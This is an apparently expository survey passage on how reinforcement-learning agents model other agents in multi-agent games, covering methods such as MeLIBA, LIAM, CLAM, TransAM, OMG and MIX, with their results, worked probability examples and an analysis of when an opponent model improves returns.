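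$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\left[\log p(\text{the other agent's future actions} \mid m, m_t)\right] - D(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions for the rest of the episode. The second is the relative entropy between the new belief and the previous one, which discourages the encoder from changing its belief more than the predictions justify.

The ego agent's policy receives the game state and the mean and spread of $q_t$. Reinforcement learning trains this policy against many agents, so it can learn to act differently when the spread is wide.

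Zintgraf and colleagues tested this on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. If neither swerves, both get −1. The opponent is one of three equally likely types, and swerves only after the ego agent has swerved one, two or three times in a row, depending on the type. A match lasts 13 rounds.

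The ego agent should swerve in round 1, since no opponent swerves yet. In round 2, going straight earns 8 against the first type and −1 against the other two, an average of 2. Swerving earns an average of only a third of a point. But with the best possible play afterwards, the totals for the whole match are:

| Opponent swerves after | Total if ego swerves in round 2 | Total if ego goes straight in round 2 |
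|---|---|---|
| One swerve | 49 | 49 |
| Two in a row | 33 | 25 |
| Three in a row | 25 | 18 |
| Average | 35.7 | 30.7 |

Going straight breaks the run of swerves, so against the second and third types the ego agent has to start the run again before it can find out which one it faces. If it were certain of facing the first type, the choice would make no difference. Patience is worth five points on average because the other types are possible. The calculation is the same kind as for a test defection in the prisoner's dilemma, except that MeLIBA's policy learns the answer by playing.

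MeLIBA learned the best strategy, which is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves and then exploit it. The lasting variable separated the three types within a couple of rounds, while the changing one tracked the number of swerves. A version without the changing variable failed to solve the game, and the earlier method of Papoudakis and Albrecht did worse still. Zintgraf and colleagues think a main reason is that the earlier method gives the policy a random sample from the belief, which hides how uncertain the belief is.

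An agent doesn't always need to represent its uncertainty explicitly. RL², a network with memory trained only for reward, also solved the game of chicken. In a second game, where two players collect coloured coins, the method that uses samples scored 10.2, about the same as MeLIBA's 10.1, while RL² scored only 7.7. The coins the partner collects reveal its favourite colour, so the ego agent may gain little from taking extra actions to discover it.

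In both games, the test opponents followed the same handwritten strategies as the training opponents. The results therefore show that MeLIBA quickly recognises familiar types, but they don't measure how well it plays with a new one.

### Agents and situations outside the training population

ToMnet's random agents show most clearly what happens when a species is unfamiliar. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained an observer on one value of $\alpha$ and tested it on others. Its predictions got worse, much as Bayesian predictions do when the prior is wrong.

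Suppose the new agent chooses each of the five actions with equal probability and happens to step left first. An ideal observer from the $\alpha = 0.01$ population now expects left with 96 per cent probability. Its expected penalty for the next action is 2.12 nats higher than a perfect model's, compared with 0.007 for an observer from the $\alpha = 3$ population. The opposite mistake carries a smaller penalty. If the agent always goes left, the penalty after one observation is 1.39 nats for the $\alpha = 3$ observer and 0.04 for the $\alpha = 0.01$ observer.

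More observations can correct either mistake, because both populations include every possible set of action probabilities and differ only in how common each set is. After ten observations with two of each action, both observers give every action a probability of exactly 20 per cent. But the best predictor for random agents only counts actions and ignores the maze, so it would never learn the rule of an agent that walks to the nearest object, however many observations it had.

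Models can also make errors when a familiar kind of agent is in an unfamiliar situation. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses short 3D animations based on experiments with infants. A model is shown an agent pursuing a goal and then rates how surprising the agent's later behaviour is. The score is the share of video pairs in which the model rates the surprising video above the expected one, so guessing gives 0.5.

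| | All kinds of trial in training | One kind of trial left out | One of four scenarios left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended ToMnet | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Planner with built-in knowledge | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Individual people scored 0.91. One kind of trial compared an agent that took a sensible route past a wall with one that went straight through the wall. The extended ToMnet scored 0.05 when its training left out this kind of trial, meaning it nearly always rated the sensible route as more surprising. It scored 1.0 when its training included such trials.

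The planner still performed well because Shu and colleagues had built in physics and the assumption that agents weigh rewards against effort. ToMnet was meant to replace this sort of handwritten prior, but here the prior worked much better. The planner also needs an accurate reconstruction of the 3D scene, which may not be available in real settings. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) likewise concludes that a human-like theory of mind probably requires some built-in structure about rational action.

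More recent systems put ToMnet inside an agent that acts. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) gives the character and mental-state embeddings to a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step, here into a plan for two players. The system makes a new plan when events diverge from the old one. In a two-player cooking game, this worked about as well as replanning at every step and required a third as many plans.

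Its teammates had seven reward profiles, such as a cook, a server and a player who just follows the other around. Each delivered soup was worth 20 points, and the table gives the average per episode:

| What guides the plan | With four past episodes of the teammate | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| The ego agent's own profile | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Own profile and both embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |

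With past episodes, the embeddings clearly helped, though pairs of agents that had trained together scored 42.0. Without past episodes, ToMCAT had to build its character embedding from the current game, and most of the benefit disappeared. Sequeira and colleagues call these teammates "unknown" because ToMCAT had no record of the particular teammate. All seven profiles had been in the training data, so the result doesn't test how ToMCAT handles a new kind of agent.

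ToMCAT's targets also reintroduce some manual design. Its ToMnet learns to predict whether the teammate's reward for each event on a fixed list is positive, negative or zero. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) goes further and trains its network to recognise intentions predefined for each game, such as picking up an onion from the pile.

ToMCAT's score may have dropped more because of how it was trained than because it failed to recognise teammates. Without past episodes, the average probability it assigned to the teammate's true profile still rose during a game, to as much as 0.89. But it had always been given four past episodes in training, so it had no practice at acting with fewer. Sequeira and colleagues suggest varying that number and sometimes providing none. Rabinowitz and colleagues did this when training ToMnet on their simpler agents,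 giving it between zero and ten past episodes.

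## Modelling others from a partial view

A warehouse robot can record its own actions and what its camera sees. It has no record of what another company's robot sees, and it misses that robot's actions whenever a shelf blocks its view. ToMnet, MeLIBA and the encoder of Grover and colleagues all need such data, or a full view of the world, even after training. Common test environments make this problem easy to overlook. *RecBayes* (2025) points out that researchers often run the standard ad hoc teamwork tasks in small, fully observable worlds, such as 5 × 5 grids.

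In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) asked whether an ego agent could model others from only its own observations and actions. Their method, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), uses the other agents' data during training but not afterwards.

### How LIAM trains

LIAM's encoder is a recurrent network, which processes one step at a time and carries a summary forward. With $i$ for the ego agent and $j$ for the modelled agent, training works as follows:

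1. At the start of an episode, one of a fixed set of policies takes control of the modelled agent. The ego agent doesn't know which.
2. At each step, the encoder receives the ego agent's new observation $o_i^t$ and previous action $a_i^{t-1}$, and updates the embedding $z^t$.
3. The ego agent's policy chooses an action from $o_i^t$ and $z^t$.
4. The decoder receives only $z^t$. It outputs an estimate $\hat o_j$ of what the modelled agent is observing and a probability for each action that agent might take.
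5. At regular intervals, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to improve these reconstructions, and adjusts the ego agent's policy to earn more reward.

Over an episode of $H$ steps, the reconstruction loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\lVert \hat o_j(z^t) - o_j^t\rVert^2 - \log \hat\pi_j(a_j^t \mid z^t)\Big], \qquad z^t = f(o_i^{1:t}, a_i^{1:t-1}).$$

The modelled agent's data are used only as reconstruction targets, so after training the ego agent needs only its policy and the encoder. The encoder learns from the reconstruction loss alone, not from rewards.

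LIAM can take the encoder's input and the decoder's targets from the same episode, unlike the method of Grover and colleagues. LIAM's encoder never receives the modelled agent's actions, and the decoder has to predict each action before the effects of that action reach the ego agent.

### Learning one's own colour from someone else

In the first of three test tasks, double speaker-listener, two agents must each reach the landmark that matches their own colour. Each sees only the other's colour, so they have to exchange messages. The modelled agent follows one of ten fixed policies, which use different messages for the same colours.

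The modelled agent's observation includes the ego agent's colour, so the decoder's target contains the fact that the ego agent lacks. With no evidence, averaging the possibilities gives the lowest squared error, which means an estimate of one third for each of three equally likely colours. The trained decoder's outputs did start at about 0.3 each.

In one episode that Papoudakis and colleagues describe, the ego agent was red, but by step 7 its decoder's best estimate was blue and the agent was moving towards the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages, and after step 10 the other agent's reactions had corrected the estimate. These messages served as tests, like the trial defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Each code was paired with one way of responding to messages, so a reaction could help reveal the code. Across episodes, LIAM identified both the ego agent's colour and the other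 agent's actions with over 90 per cent accuracy after ten steps.

### Returns and what they measure

The second task was level-based foraging on a 20 × 20 grid. The ego agent saw only four cells in each direction, at most 81 of the 400 cells. Its partner followed one of four handwritten rules or one of six policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the third task, the ego agent was prey with a limited view. It gained a point if one predator caught it alone and lost a point if two or more did, so it mattered whether the predators were arriving together. This task also had ten fixed policies, each a combination of handwritten and trained predators.

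Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with five alternatives, all trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm:

- a full-information model, whose encoder reads the modelled agent's trajectory even while the ego agent is acting
- a policy with memory but no explicit agent model
- a classifier that learns which of the ten policies is present
- VariBad, which learns to predict the ego agent's own observations
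- CARL, which learns to match the ego agent's trajectory with the modelled agent's trajectory from the same episode

In all three tasks, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the full-information model than to those of the policy without an agent model. The classifier came close to LIAM in double speaker-listener, where the codes made the policies easy to tell apart, but it fell further behind when Papoudakis and colleagues made 100 policies by combining every code with every way of moving. In the other two tasks, the classifier could not separate the policies.

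These scores come from tests with the same policies that LIAM trained with. In *JaxAHT* (2026), a benchmark with unfamiliar teammates, LIAM beat a learner without an agent model on one kitchen layout but not in foraging or a small version of the card game Hanabi.

The returns also don't show how much LIAM gains from modelling the other agent's policy. In foraging and the predator game, the modelled agents see the whole map, so a decoder that reconstructs their observations also reconstructs parts of the world that the ego agent can't see. An embedding that helps locate hidden food would raise the return even if it contained no information about the partner's policy. The full-information model has the same advantage, since it receives those observations directly.

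Papoudakis and colleagues tested which parts of LIAM matter, but only in double speaker-listener. Returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only the actions or only the observations, and when the encoder lost either input. The worst version reconstructed the ego agent's own action and next observation, using none of the modelled agent's data. Both targets therefore matter in this task. But removing the observation target also removed the ego agent's colour, so the result may not carry over to tasks where the other agent's observation is less revealing.

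### Matching excerpts in place of reconstruction

LIAM still needs the modelled agent's observations during training. Ma and colleagues removed this requirement with CLAM, which learns entirely from the ego agent's observations. CLAM has no decoder. Training takes two random excerpts from each recorded episode, blanks out some of the steps in one of them, and rewards the encoder for giving both excerpts similar embeddings. For a batch of $N$ episodes, the loss for episode $n$ is

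$$-\log\frac{\exp(c'_n\cdot c''_n/\delta)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(c'_n\cdot c''_k/\delta)},$$

where $c'_n$ and $c''_n$ are the embeddings of its two excerpts and $\delta$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. With four episodes and $\delta = 1$, the loss is 1.39 if all the products are equal. It falls to 0.34 if the matching excerpt scores 2 and the others score 0.

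This rewards the encoder for recognising an episode rather than a policy. Two episodes with the same opponent still count as different, and the encoder could match excerpts by anything that stays constant within an episode, such as the position of an obstacle. The embeddings still contained information about the opponent. In a predator game, a separate network predicted the predators' actions from the embedding and the current observation. Its accuracy was about 20 per cent at the start, around 50 per cent after ten steps and over 70 per cent after thirty. Without the embedding, its accuracy stayed below 50 per cent.

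Ma and colleagues compared CLAM with plain reinforcement learning, LIAM, and a 2018 method by Grover and colleagues. The tasks were foraging, the predator game and two battles from the strategy game StarCraft in which one of the ego side's units followed a hostile policy. CLAM had the highest returns in all four tasks and improved on plain reinforcement learning by at least 28 per cent. LIAM came second on average.

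CLAM's success is surprising, because CARL also learns by matching and did worse than LIAM in the 2021 experiments. The choice of pairs may explain the difference. CARL matches the ego agent's trajectory with the modelled agent's, and Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that it can do so using a single shared fact, such as the cell where the modelled agent is standing. Its embedding then needn't contain anything else. CLAM's excerpts often cover different parts of an episode, and the blanked-out steps make it harder to rely on one detail. But CLAM and LIAM also have different encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

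### A Transformer in place of the recurrent encoder

TransAM, by Wallace and colleagues, keeps LIAM's reconstruction targets but replaces the recurrent encoder with a Transformer, which doesn't have to rely on a running summary. TransAM also takes the ego agent's past rewards as input.

| | LIAM | CLAM | TransAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Recurrent network | Transformer | Transformer |
| Input while acting | Own observations and actions | Own observations | Own observations, actions and rewards |
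| Training task | Reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions | Match excerpts from the same episode | Same as LIAM |
| Other agents' data in training | Required | Not required | Required |

Wallace and colleagues tested TransAM in a predator game, a navigation task, a cooking game and foraging. It matched or exceeded an "oracle" that received the other agents' observations and actions during play. Extra information can't lower the best achievable return, so where TransAM did better, the oracle had not learned to use its information fully. LIAM's returns were similar to TransAM's, so the Transformer made little difference to how well the ego agent played.

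TransAM predicted actions better than every other method in the navigation and cooking tasks, but better predictions did not reliably lead to higher returns. Another Transformer method, PEL, predicted actions at least as well as TransAM in three of the four tasks and had the lowest returns in most of them. LIAM's predictions were worse than PEL's, but its returns were much higher.

The navigation task also tests the reconstruction targets. When TransAM's decoder predicted only the other agents' actions, its accuracy on them fell from 85.7 to 72.1 per cent, and the return fell slightly, from −48.76 to −49.93. Reconstructing the other agents' observations seems to have helped the network predict their actions.

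### A modelled agent that is never in view

An ego agent can model another agent it never sees if that agent's actions leave traces. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) uses a game in which two agents face a pair of doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. Each agent can listen for growls or open a door. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. The only sign that the other agent has opened a door is a creak, which the ego agent may mishear.

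Suppose a patient agent opens a door in one step out of five and an impatient one in four out of five, and the two types are equally likely. The ego agent hears correctly 90 per cent of the time and gets each of the two wrong observations 5 per cent of the time. It therefore hears silence in a given step with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73 if the other agent is patient, and 0.22 if it is impatient. After the ego agent hears silence for three steps, the probability that the other agent is patient is 97 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if its hearing were perfect.

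If the modelled agent's actions don't affect what the ego agent observes, the history contains no evidence about the modelled agent's policy. Papoudakis and colleagues name this as a limit of LIAM, whose embedding then represents only an average over the training policies. This is a problem only if the modelled agent affects the ego agent's rewards, as a colleague in another building might if their work counted towards a shared bonus. TransAM could learn something from the bonus if it arrived during the episode, because TransAM takes rewards as input.

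### Two policies that look the same

Suppose a partner leaves through a door and always returns five minutes later with a crate. Under one policy the partner takes the north corridor, and under another it takes the south. The ego agent can't see either corridor from where it works. The two policies give every possible history $h_i$ the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. Access to the partner's data in training doesn't help, because the encoder receives identical inputs in both cases. If the two policies are equally common, LIAM's best estimate of the partner's position is the midpoint between the corridors, which may be inside a wall.

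Whether this matters depends on the ego agent's task. If it only unpacks the crates, the best response is the same for both policies. Suppose instead that it has to clear one corridor of obstacles and earns 10 points for choosing the one its partner uses, but finds out its score only after the shift. However long it watches the door, it can expect only 5 points, whereas an agent that knew the route would earn 10.

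More generally, if two policies look the same whatever the ego agent does, and its rewards depend only on what it observes and does, then it gets the same expected return against both however it plays, so the best responses to both are the same. Failing to distinguish the policies can matter only if rewards depend on something the ego agent doesn't observe, or if the policies look the same only because of how the ego agent has been acting. For example, an unconditional cooperator and a grim trigger look the same until someone defects. In the corridor example, the ego agent could walk over and look. LIAM's reconstruction loss doesn't train the policy to do this, so the agent will learn to look only if doing so raises its return during reinforcement learning.

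Earlier work used the same idea to shorten lists of hypotheses. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, simulated a school bully who considers 66 possible models of a teacher. The teacher could choose among 2,401 punishment policies, but for any given bully the 66 models led to only four or five different policies. Pynadath and Marsella merged models that predict the same behaviour, and proposed also merging models that predict different behaviour if confusing them does not leave the ego agent worse off, which is the test needed for the corridors.

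In a milder case, CLAM's embeddings of two of the ten predator teams overlapped. Ma and colleagues found that these teams behaved similarly. The overlap is harmless if the prey should respond to both teams in the same way.

The ego agent may therefore not need to reconstruct the other agent's full trajectory. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) proves that an agent can drop hidden parts of the world from its model without losing any value if it tracks how they influence the part it retains. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) specifies that the retained part must include every variable that directly affects the agent's observations and reward. LIAM's decoder does not select variables this way, and its output grows in proportion to the number of agents.

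### When the training data are available

LIAM and TransAM need other agents' data during training, but not while the ego agent acts. This is realistic when one developer controls all the training agents, as in a simulator, where recording what each agent observes takes almost no effort. A company that runs a fleet of robots, or a game server that stores what every player could see, could also supply the data. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, likewise use the full state only in training, to label the destinations of opponents that may be out of sight. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) extends LIAM to teams in which every agent is learning, where each agent's data can serve as targets for the others.

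The requirement is much harder to meet for rival firms' robots or for people. Ma and colleagues give human partners as their main example, since a camera can record what someone does but not what they notice. A developer could train LIAM on simulated people instead, but the model would depend on how closely they resemble real ones. LIAM also couldn't keep training on real partners after deployment, because its decoder would have no targets. CLAM's loss needs only the ego agent's own observations, so in principle its encoder could keep learning after deployment.

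## What to predict, and when the prediction helps

LIAM trains its encoder only to help its decoder make predictions, so the choice of what to predict determines which differences between agents the ego agent can respond to. The prediction target is therefore a prior that contains the designer's guess about what matters in the game, though the guess is less visible than in a handwritten list of types.

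The right thing to predict depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is the next move, because every round starts from the same state. In chess, White can advance the queen's pawn and the pawn to its left in either order and reach the same position, if Black's reply is the same. Predicting the next move therefore requires predicting which pawn White will advance first, while predicting the position two moves ahead does not.

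The prediction target can also be the ego agent's own future reward, on the view that another agent matters only for its effect on that reward.

| Prediction target | What the embedding has to keep | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Habits from one move to the next | Where the moves lead |
| Current observation | What the other agent can see, such as its cards | How it responds to what it sees |
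| Future state | Where the game is heading | The route there |
| Destination | The place the other agent is making for | The rest of the future state |
| Ego agent's future reward | Whatever affects the ego agent's score | Differences that the ego agent's current play doesn't expose |

How much a model learns about an opponent by predicting rewards depends on how the ego agent plays. In rock-paper-scissors, an ego agent that chooses at random gets the same mix of wins, draws and losses against everyone, and one that has learned to beat every opponent wins every round. In both cases the rewards don't depend on the opponent, so a model can predict them without learning anything about the opponent.

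### Predicting a future state

Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, argue that predicting the next action is short-sighted. Their example is an opponent that walks from (0, 0) to (2, 2) on a grid in four steps, for which there are six possible routes. If all six are equally likely, there are 1.8 nats of uncertainty about the route even though the destination is certain. But the argument depends on how the opponent moves. If it always goes up before it goes right, an action model can predict every step. An ego agent that wants to avoid a collision also needs to know those steps more than the destination.

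Their method, OMG, predicts an embedding of a future state, which they call a subgoal. It works as follows:

1. Before the main training, a variational autoencoder learns to compress states of the game into embeddings.
2. After each episode, a selector goes back over the record. For every step $t$ it picks one of the next $H$ states as the subgoal.
3. An inference network learns to produce the embedding of that state from the trajectory up to step $t$.
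4. The ego agent chooses its actions from the current state and the inferred embedding. Early in training it often learns from the selector's embedding instead, because the inference network is still unreliable.

The selector relies on $V(s, g)$, the return the ego agent expects from state $s$ when the subgoal's embedding is $g$. For cooperative games it picks

$$\arg\max_{s' \in \{s^{t+1},\dots,s^{t+H}\}} V(s^t, g(s')),$$

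which is the upcoming state that looks best for the ego agent. A conservative version for other games takes the minimum. So a "subgoal" here need not be anything the other agent wants. It is a state that the game did reach, chosen because of what it means for the ego agent.

Yu and colleagues expect this to help with unfamiliar agents, because different policies often pass through the same states. They tested it in three StarCraft battles, using 30 partner policies that the ego agent had not trained with. The optimistic version had the highest win rates, ahead of LIAM and a simpler action model. The conservative version did about as well as a learner without any model. In a foraging game, OMG scored about as well as the action models but finished in fewer steps.

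The choice of $H$ also matters. With $H = 1$ the method is close to predicting the next action, and with $H = 10$ performance fell because the selector could skip important states. In foraging, the opponent's later path passed through the inferred subgoal less than about one time in six, even at the end of training. An exact match is a strict test, though, and an embedding of a nearby state could still be useful.

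In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues gave one learner the opponent's true next action and another the opponent's true destination, so neither had to predict anything. After 100,000 steps, the learner given the destination had accurate value estimates for more of the grid. After ten million steps the two were about equally good, so in this case knowing the destination mainly made learning faster.

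### Mixing four targets

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues avoid a single choice of target. Their system, MIX, has four recurrent encoders, and each reads only the ego agent's observations and previous actions. During training, each encoder $k$ has its own decoder $h_k$ and its own target:

- the opponents' next actions
- the opponents' current observations
- the joint state one or two steps ahead
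- the ego agent's total reward over the next $m$ steps, where $m$ is between 2 and 10 depending on the game

The first three minimise a squared error, $\lVert h_k(z_k^t) - y_k^t\rVert^2$, where $z_k^t$ is the embedding and $y_k^t$ the target. The reward encoder uses a matching loss of the same form as CLAM's, but this loss trains it to match each embedding with the reward total that followed that step, as distinct from the totals that followed the other steps in the training batch. In the predator game, a squared error on the same total worked noticeably worse.

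MIX then combines the four embeddings. It first maps each one to a vector $e_k^t$ of a common length. A gating layer $g$ reads all four vectors and outputs a score for each coordinate of each vector, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$[w_1^t, \dots, w_4^t] = \text{softmax}\big(g([e_1^t, \dots, e_4^t])\big), \qquad z^t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k^t \odot e_k^t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. If the scores for one coordinate are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first encoder gets 71 per cent of the weight for that coordinate and the others get about 10 per cent each. The weights can differ between coordinates. The gate and the policy learn together from the ego agent's rewards, while each encoder learns only from its own prediction loss.

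### What the bound on value uncertainty says

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues justify the reward encoder with an inequality. Let $\mathcal{H}$ stand for entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If $G^t$ is the ego agent's total discounted return from step $t$, and $z_r^t$ is the reward encoder's embedding, then

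$$\mathcal{H}(G^t \mid o_i^t, z_r^t) \;\le\; \mathcal{H}(r^{t+1:t+m}) - I(z_r^t;\, r^{t+1:t+m}) + C.$$

The proof splits the return into the next $m$ rewards and the rewards after them. The constant $C$ is the uncertainty about the later rewards, which the embedding doesn't change. Suppose there are four equally likely sequences for the next $m$ rewards, which gives an entropy of 1.39 nats. If the embedding narrows the four down to two, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, and the upper bound on the uncertainty about the return drops by the same amount.

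This guarantee is fairly weak. In foraging, $m$ was 2 in episodes of up to 50 steps, so $C$ can cover most of the return. The inequality also doesn't involve other agents, so an embedding could lower the ceiling by predicting the next rewards from how close the ego agent is to food.

The researchers therefore checked whether the reward embeddings identify the opponent. They froze the encoders, trained a linear classifier on 1,600 episodes to predict the opponent from the embedding, and tested it on 400 others. In poker, the predator game and foraging, the classifier performed well above chance with either the reward embedding or the combined one, and better than with embeddings from an untrained encoder of the same design. The untrained encoder is a useful control because a recurrent network with random weights also retains some information about its input, although in poker its result was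 near chance.

### Which target did best in which game

In Kuhn poker, a three-card game with one round of betting, the opponents followed simple rules with two adjustable probabilities. In foraging and the predator game, they were policies trained by reinforcement learning, with separate sets for training and testing. In football, the ego agent started with the ball against six players run by the game's built-in program, and it faced only those players in both training and testing.

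With familiar opponents, MIX had the highest or joint-highest returns in all four games. LIAM matched it in poker, as did OMG in the easier versions of foraging. With new opponents, all the methods did worse and the results were noisier. MIX still matched or beat the others except in one version of foraging, where OMG was slightly ahead. The new poker opponents were probably a mild test, because the researchers drew one from each region of the rule space in which the same counter-strategy wins. If the training opponents also covered those regions, the ego agent had already learned a good reply to each new opponent.

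Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared the targets by giving the policy one embedding at a time. Each target did poorly in at least one game. Future reward was the best single target in foraging and the predator game but did badly in poker, where the opponent's observation, which includes the opponent's hidden card, worked best. Predicting the next action was generally weak but highly competitive in football. MIX beat each individual target in foraging and football, matched the best one in the predator game, and came slightly behind the observation target in poker.

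Performance depended on more than the prediction target. In poker, OMG, which predicts future states, did worse than LIAM, but MIX's own future-state encoder was one of the two best. In the predator game, OMG also did worse than a learner with no opponent model when the opponents were similar to each other. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, who had to adapt OMG to work with a partial view, attribute this to the difficulty of reconstructing the whole state from such a view.

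Running four encoders also takes longer. MIX averaged 5.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.7 for LIAM and 1.8 without a model. The extra weights don't seem to explain MIX's better results, since it stayed ahead when the models were the same size in one version of foraging and one of the predator game.

### Predicting where a rival is heading

Petran and Edelkamp chose a narrower prediction target and asked when predicting it helps. In their game, two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid. Each agent sees only cells within a radius of two or five, and cannot see through walls. The first to reach an item gets one goal. One map has five items close together in the centre, and the other, sparser map has seven spread out behind walls. Both maps are symmetrical, so an agent that plays as well as its rival collects half the food on average, which is 3.5 goals on the sparse map.

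The agent model is a Transformer that takes as input up to 50 of the learner's past observations and the changes between consecutive ones. It outputs a heatmap of the probability that each cell is the rival's destination. After a training episode ends, each step is labelled with the cell where the rival next collected food, or with the rival's final position if it collected nothing more. Training uses slightly blurred labels so that a near miss is penalised less than a distant one.

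The heatmap goes into the learner's value network as an extra map layer, alongside the wall and food layers. A baseline learner has the same network without this layer. The Transformer has to train beforehand on games between handwritten agents. Otherwise, its early heatmaps are noise, and the value network learns to ignore them and keeps doing so.

Both learners trained against a rival that goes for the nearest food it believes is still there, unless it believes the learner is closer to that food. They then also faced a forager, which picks an item at random, and a tracker, which sees the whole map. Among the items the tracker can reach before the learner, it goes for the one nearest the learner.

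Petran and Edelkamp ran every experiment with both three-step and one-step updates to the value estimates. A three-step update uses three real rewards before relying on the network's estimate of what follows, and a one-step update uses only one. The baseline trained well with three-step updates but was often unstable with one-step updates, while the learner with the heatmap never collapsed. On the sparse map, all three of the baseline's one-step runs with the wider view ended below half of the 3.5 goals.

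The table gives the heatmap learner's lead over the baseline on the sparse map, in goals per episode. For the "blanked" columns, the researchers set the trained learner's heatmap to zero during the test games.

| Rival | View radius | Three-step | Three-step, blanked | One-step | One-step, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rival | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Training rival | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
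| Unmet forager | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Unmet forager | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

In the well-trained, three-step runs, the heatmap added 0.31 to 0.52 goals against the forager that the learner had not met, and almost nothing against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp attribute the difference to what the learner already knows. It can't see a forager's destination, which is a fact about the world, but the tracker's destination follows from the learner's own position.

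If the learner uses the predictions during play, blanking the heatmap should remove its lead, but if the predictions only made training steadier, the lead should remain. With three-step updates, blanking removed the lead in five of the six cases, so the learner was using the predictions in those five. With one-step updates, some of the lead remained against every rival, so much of the benefit in those runs came from steadier training.

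The learner had never trained with an empty heatmap, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. That could also be why the learner often did worse than the baseline when its heatmap was blanked. Swapping in a heatmap from another episode would remove the information while keeping the input normal in appearance. The cause of the steadier training is also unclear, because the heatmap summarises a history that the baseline does not receive, and another summary of that history might have worked as well.

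Each setting had only three training runs, and results sometimes varied widely between runs. The gain of 0.31 goals has a standard deviation of 0.31, so it could easily be chance, whereas the gain of 0.52 has a standard deviation of 0.10. The one-step figures for the narrower view leave out a baseline run that collapsed. The unmet forager was new only to the learner, because its behaviour was in the Transformer's pre-training data. The result therefore shows that the learner's way of using the heatmap carries over to another rival, but not that the Transformer can predict an unfamiliar one.

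### When a model pays

The most that an ego agent can gain from knowing who it faces has a simple form. If $P(\theta)$ is the probability of meeting agent $\theta$, and $U(\pi, \theta)$ is the return from playing policy $\pi$ with it, the gain is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\max_\pi U(\pi,\theta) \;-\; \max_\pi \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta).$$

The first term lets the ego agent choose a separate best response for each agent. The second makes it use one policy for all of them, though that policy can still react to anything the ego agent observes.

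Suppose two items of food are worth a point each, and a rival always reaches its chosen item first. The ego agent must choose an item before the rival moves. If half of all rivals go left and half go right, the ego agent earns 1 point when it knows which kind of rival it faces and 0.5 on average when it doesn't, so the knowledge is worth 0.5. If nine in ten go left, the knowledge is worth only 0.1. It is worth nothing if there is a third one-point item that rivals never go for, if the ego agent can see the rival set off before choosing, or if every rival copies the ego agent's choice.

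A model of the other agents therefore helps only if they differ, their differences change the best response, and the ego agent can't already see those differences. The experiments mostly fit this. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues made some sets of opponents more varied by rewarding each new opponent for acting differently from the earlier ones. The gaps between modelling methods were generally larger when the opponents were more varied.

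On Petran and Edelkamp's dense map, a learner that loses a race for one item can find another nearby, so the rival's destination has little effect on the best move. Wherever the baseline trained well on that map, the heatmap added at most 0.23 goals. For teamwork, *JaxAHT* similarly found that agent modelling helps mainly in role-based tasks.

The benefit of prediction also depends on what the ego agent can already see. Petran and Edelkamp gave both learners a map of where the food and the rival probably were. On the sparse map with the wider view, this cut the heatmap learner's advantage against the training rival from 0.96 goals to 0.04. About 60 per cent of the drop came from the baseline improving, and the rest from the heatmap learner getting worse. With the narrower view, the heatmap learner kept an advantage of 0.60 goals.

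However, seeing where another agent is doesn't reveal its policy. When Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues let the prey see all the predators at any distance, MIX kept a clear lead over the learner with no model. A version with one shared encoder for all four targets lost its lead, so a model's advantage when all the predators are visible may depend on how well the model is built.

A policy with memory can also learn to model its partner without a separate prediction target. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents on reward alone in a cooking game, with partners that were fast or slow at preparing ingredients and at serving soup. The trained agent could tell its partner which job to do. With partners whose combinations of speeds were new, it tended to assign them the job they were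 faster at, and a linear classifier could decode the partner's speeds from the network's memory.

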